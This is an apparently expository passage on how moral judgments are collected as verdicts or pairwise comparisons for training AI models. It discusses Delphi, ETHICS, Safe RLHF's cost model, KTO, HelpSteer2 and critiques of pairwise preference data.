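Comparisons are harder to turn back into verdicts because they show how the odds of acceptance differ between two acts, but not how high those odds are. A log-odds gap of 0.85 fits acceptance rates of 70% and 50%, but it also roughly fits 98% and 95.5%, where nearly everyone accepts both acts, or 4.5% and 2%, where nearly everyone rejects both.

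The rule assumes that an annotator's verdicts on the two acts are independent, which is often false when the same people judge both. In the earlier example of three replies to the hospital visitor, 60% accept the soothing reply and 40% accept the stern one. The rule predicts that 69% would prefer the soothing reply, but only 60% do, because each annotator accepts exactly one of the two.

### Comparisons in moral datasets

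Delphi's "relative" mode, which compared two actions, produced the system's most offensive rankings. Jiang and colleagues took 28,296 pairs of actions from Scruples and used 23,596 of them to train this mode in the same model that gave verdicts. A prefix marked the input as a pair, and the model's output was the more acceptable action. It matched the annotators' choice 77.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for always giving the most common answer and at most 55.0% for GPT-3.

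Delphi's comparison mode and reward models both learn from pairs, but a reward model scores each option separately, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C. Delphi reads both actions at once and picks one, so it can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Its comparisons also need not agree with its verdicts. In the outputs that Jiang and colleagues print, Delphi sensibly rates stabbing a cheeseburger as more acceptable than stabbing the owner of a cheeseburger store, but it also rates eating meat that expired a week ago as more acceptable than eating meat that expired three days ago. The journal version concentrates on Delphi's other two modes.

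The utilitarianism part of ETHICS is closer to a reward model. As *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) explains, a model reads one scenario and scores how pleasant it is for the person in it. The model gets a test pair right if it gives the more pleasant scenario the higher score. The dataset has about 23,000 pairs, which *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024) divides into 14,000 for training, 5,000 for testing and 4,000 for a harder test. Crowdworkers ranked the scenarios as a typical person from the United States would.

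A high pleasantness score does not imply moral approval. A thief may enjoy an afternoon spending the stolen money, and this task would score that afternoon highly. A utilitarian would add up such scores for everyone affected before judging the theft, but the dataset omits that step. Its makers also had a second group of workers re-rank the scenarios and discarded sets with substantial disagreement, so the score is fitted only to rankings on which workers largely agreed. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* criticises measuring well-being with a single number, which may miss long-term effects and differences in how people react.

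Training on verdicts helped a little with this ranking task. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Delphi ranked 84.9% of the standard test pairs correctly, compared with 82.8% for T5-11B, the general model it descends from. On the harder pairs, Delphi scored 76.0% and T5-11B scored 70.4%. The gain on the standard pairs was Delphi's smallest relative gain on ETHICS, and the largest, about 100%, was on duties. These relative gains aren't directly comparable, however, because the baseline on duties was much lower. Random guessing gets half of the pairs right, whereas duty items come in groups of four and count only if the model gets all four right.

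*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compared two kinds of training on all five parts of ETHICS. Models trained to score preferred examples higher did much better on the pleasantness rankings than models trained to imitate good examples, but the two did about equally well on the four parts with yes-or-no labels. Learning a score seems to help when the quality being judged comes in degrees, and to add little when the labels have only two values.

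Verdicts can also produce a ranking without training on pairs. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) presents a model that judges whether a value, such as pleasure, supports or opposes a statement. To rank two scenarios, the researchers gave it four statements: that the first is more pleasurable, that it is less pleasurable, and the same two claims about the second. They added up the probabilities that favoured the first scenario and compared the total with the equivalent total for the second. Asking in both directions reduces the effect of wording. However, each verdict is already about a comparison between the two scenarios, so it is easier to convert into a ranking than separate verdicts on each scenario would be.

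### Delphi as a guide for stories and games

Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi's verdicts to steer another program. They took GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned it on five-sentence stories and gave it an opening sentence. The model wrote five possible next sentences, and Delphi judged the story so far with each one attached. The score was:

score = P(positive) − P(negative)

The program kept the highest-scoring sentence and repeated the process until the story was complete. When several candidates scored above 0.999, it chose among them at random to keep the stories varied. Three annotators rated each of 100 stories on four moral foundations, how well things turned out for the characters, and writing quality. The table compares Delphi with the best alternative on each measure. The alternatives were two standard ways of choosing probable text and a program that picked the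 sentence with the most positive sentiment.

| Annotators' rating | With Delphi | Best alternative | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 51.3 | 39.3 | +30.5% |
| Fairness | 36.3 | 31.0 | +17.1% |
| Loyalty | 36.7 | 32.0 | +14.7% |
| Sanctity | 43.7 | 39.0 | +12.1% |
| Effect on the characters | 64.2 | 51.0 | +25.9% |
| Language quality | 63.6 | 64.2 | −0.9% |

The writing hardly suffered. Delphi also did more than choose cheerful sentences, since it outscored the sentiment program, which was the best alternative on every measure except fairness. But only the gains on care and on the characters' fortunes were statistically significant against the best alternative. With 100 stories, the other three gains could be due to chance.

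Subtracting Delphi's negative probability from its positive probability gives a score of 0 to a sentence with a discretionary probability of 1, and also to a sentence with positive and negative probabilities of 0.5 each. For a children's story, a developer might want to avoid only the second kind of sentence.

Choosing the best of five sentences puts little pressure on a classifier. Text games put more pressure on it, because a program plays them many times and learns which actions raise its score. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated the moral character of thousands of possible events in 25 text adventure games, from theft to acts of kindness. They then combined a game-playing program with a classifier trained on the commonsense morality part of ETHICS. When the classifier was confident enough that an action was immoral, the program lowered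 its estimate of that action's value by a fixed amount. The program behaved less harmfully and got about as far in the games as it had without the classifier. This is limited evidence that a classifier can reduce harm without hindering play, because programs of that time completed only a small part of these games and so had little progress to lose.

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used the same games and restricted the player to actions in line with social norms. Jiang and colleagues describe this work as using Delphi to supply the player's prior knowledge of what is acceptable. The resulting player performed 4% better at the games than strong earlier methods and behaved harmfully 25% less often. Ruling out bad actions leaves fewer to explore, which can speed up learning when those actions were also useless for winning.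 A game that can be won only by stealing a key would be a harder test. The two groups of researchers overlap, and nobody has shown that the method transfers from games to an assistant's replies.

In both the stories and the games, the conversion keeps the classifier's zero point, so a program can reject every option when all are bad. A story program that always keeps the highest-scoring of five sentences loses this advantage.

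### A cost with a zero point

*Safe RLHF* collects both verdicts and comparisons on the same replies. Crowdworkers first labelled each reply safe or unsafe, with "safe" allowed only if the reply posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of replies to the same question, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The safety labels and harmlessness rankings train a second model, the cost model, whose score C rises with harm.

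Write H for the reply that annotators ranked as more harmful and L for the other. Each reply has a sign s, which is +1 if its label is "unsafe" and −1 if it is "safe". With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the cost model's loss for one pair is:

loss = −ln σ(C(H) − C(L)) − ln σ(s_H × C(H)) − ln σ(s_L × C(L))

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, with harm in place of quality. It pushes the cost of the more harmful reply above the cost of the other and depends only on the difference between the two costs. The second and third terms are the cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier. The term for an unsafe reply falls as the reply's cost rises above zero, and the term for a safe reply falls as the reply's cost drops below zero.

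The two label terms can also be read as comparisons. *Safe RLHF* introduces an imaginary reply on the border between safe and unsafe and gives it a cost of zero. A reply labeled unsafe is then treated as more harmful than the imaginary one, and a reply labeled safe as less harmful. Nobody has to write the imaginary reply, because the formula uses only its cost.

The visitor wants to hide a diagnosis so that her friend won't change her will. Both of the assistant's replies offer a workable plan. Annotators label both "unsafe" but rank one as more harmful. The table shows the loss for three sets of costs, all with a gap of 0.4.

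| Cost of the worse plan | Cost of the other plan | Pairwise term | Label terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.51 | 2.08 | 2.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 1.04 | 1.55 |
| 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

An ordinary reward model would treat the three rows as equivalent. The label terms favour the last row, where both plans are clearly on the unsafe side. Comparisons alone do not capture this information.

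*Safe RLHF* then trains the assistant to maximize reward while keeping the cost at or below zero. Ideally every reply would meet this limit, but in practice the method limits the average cost, with an adjustable margin for developers who want to be stricter. The training signal is the reward minus λ times the cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The researchers applied the whole procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and human evaluators found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful.

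A limit on the average cost lets very safe replies offset dangerous ones, which a limit on each reply would not. If 95 replies have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, and the assistant passes even though five of its replies are unsafe according to the labels. The cost model keeps zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe replies, but that boundary is partly lost when the assistant trains against the model.

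In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that comparisons outnumber labels. Five replies to one question make ten pairs but have only five safety labels. They argue that the ranking can push a harmless reply into the unsafe range just because the others are safer.

Whether that happens depends on how often each label counts. Suppose all five replies are harmless and start with a cost of zero. The reply ranked most harmful is in four comparisons, and each pushes its cost up with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 2. If its label counts once, the label pushes the cost down with a strength of only 0.5, so the cost rises above zero. But the loss in *Safe RLHF* includes the labels of both replies in every pair, so the label counts four times and its total push of 2 cancels the rise. As the other replies' costs fall, the comparisons push less,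 and the label moves the cost below zero.

Even if labels count once, long training should fix the error, because lowering all five costs together satisfies the labels and leaves the comparisons unchanged. The objection is therefore strongest when training stops early or when annotators' rankings conflict with their own labels. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that take images as well as text, also lets developers change the balance directly by choosing a weight that multiplies the label terms.

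Pandit and colleagues instead drop the comparisons for harm and train a classifier on safe and unsafe labels. They report that it agrees with human safety judgments about 92% of the time on a benchmark they compiled. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a basic lock, and the assistant replies that it takes a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The *Safe RLHF* cost model scored this harmless reply 0.80, on the unsafe side, and the classifier scored it 0.05. Pandit and colleagues attribute the cost model's score to alarming keywords. That is a different fault from the imbalance between comparisons and labels, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label format.

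The classifier also loses information about severity. Its output is the probability that a reply is unsafe, so a clear case of minor harm can score as high as a clear case of grave harm, though the annotators' rankings would have separated the two. Verdicts restore the zero point, but where to put it is a moral decision. Pandit and colleagues count any content that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intention.

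### Direct tests of the label format

Most studies that compare ratings with comparisons use different data for each, so a difference in results could come from the data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, avoided this by collecting comparisons for HelpSteer2, a dataset whose replies already had ratings on a five-point scale. They trained reward models of both kinds on matched data and found the two complementary. Their best model combined both and scored 94.1 on RewardBench, above more than 140 other reward models at the time. But RewardBench tests models on pairs, so, as with OPRM, the result can't show whether the ratings also taught the model at what score a reply becomes bad.

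In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on single replies labelled good or bad. Their method measures how much more likely each reply has become since training began and uses the average change as a reference point. Training moves good replies above that point and bad replies below it. In models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat training on comparisons. These labels are also easier for companies to collect, since a user can rate one reply without reading a second.

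The researchers could also convert existing comparisons by calling every chosen reply good and every rejected reply bad. This would label the frank reply "bad" whenever an annotator preferred the soothing one, although all hundred annotators in the earlier example accept the frank reply. It would also give the label "good" to the better organised of the two plans to hide a diagnosis. Good results on general helpfulness don't show that such errors are harmless in moral cases, where the difference between "worse" and "wrong" matters most.

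People tend to agree more when they compare items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings in both formats, and their comparisons agreed better than their scores on all four overall measures. The advantage was largest for overall quality and the painting's conception, and smallest for its use of colour. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result with eight participants. To compare the formats, the researchers turned each participant's ratings into comparisons by keeping only the pairs rated differently, which removed the ties.

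Those ties can make up most of the data. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged outputs of known quality, some by comparing two outputs and others by using expert-written rubrics. Comparisons recovered the known order better and took a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for rubrics. When the researchers compared two outputs on a single rubric criterion, about three quarters of the results were ties, because an excellent output and a middling one could earn the same points. Coarse verdicts have the same weakness, since two acts labeled "okay" yield no comparison even if nearly everyone thinks one is kinder.

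When annotators compare moral cases instead of giving a verdict on each, higher agreement doesn't always mean better labels. People who agree that one lie is worse than another may still disagree about whether either is wrong, and comparisons don't record that disagreement. Part of the gain in agreement may come from leaving out the question on which annotators differ.

A study could settle this by having the same annotators judge the same moral items both ways. No published study seems to have done so and compared the results, though several come close:

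- *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) had five annotators choose the better option in each pair and rate how far moral and other standards applied to it. The ratings describe the pair, so they are not separate verdicts on its two options. The researchers also used the answers mainly to select clear items, and discarded pairs on which too few annotators gave the intended answers.
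- *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked the same people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the questions in up to ten sessions. This can show how often people change their choices, but every question was a comparison.
- *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) presented moral dilemmas with two options in one experiment and four in another, adding a compromise and a new way of framing the problem. It varied the number of options, and participants always picked one.

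The crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* gave both safety labels and rankings for the same replies, but the method uses them together, and safety covers only part of morality. With moral verdicts and comparisons on the same acts, researchers could test the log-odds rule directly. If 70% of annotators accept one act and 50% accept another, the rule predicts that, among annotators with a preference, 70% will prefer the first. A large gap between the predicted and actual choices would show that the formats measure different things, or that annotators' verdicts on the two acts are strongly linked.

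### What both formats leave out

Some moral views don't fit into either verdicts or comparisons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish a person's preference about one case from her view of how a rule should work across all cases. For example, someone may want a kidney allocation system to avoid putting most of the burden on one group. Whether the system should choose a particular patient then depends on whom it chooses in other cases, which a question about two patients leaves out. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons can completely erase some views of this kind, however much data is collected.

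Verdicts have the same limitation, because each one also concerns a single case. Suppose an annotator thinks that an assistant should judge the hospital lie the same way whether the visitor is proud of it or ashamed. She could label every reply "good" or "bad", or compare every pair, without expressing this view, so converting her labels from one format to the other can't recover it.

Flanigan and Si also consider people who can't decide between two options. A person may be torn, as between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers, or indifferent, as when a runaway trolley threatens either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A forced choice records both as ordinary preferences. The Bradley–Terry model treats any hesitation as random variation around a difference in scores. Flanigan and Si show that the model fits their account only when people's priorities apply case by case and never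 truly conflict.

In simulations, forcing people to choose an answer led to large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. Letting people report that they were undecided reduced the number of questions needed to learn their views, even when they didn't say whether the cause was conflict or indifference. The simulated people always reported their state correctly, but a real annotator might choose "undecided" to finish sooner.

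A Delphi-style "discretionary" label records something similar for a single act, but it doesn't show whether the annotator finds the act trivial or feels torn about it. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in words and using those statements to interpret their comparisons. For the hospital visitor, an annotator could write that honesty matters more when the friend still has decisions to make, a condition that neither an "okay" label nor a preference for the frank reply would record.
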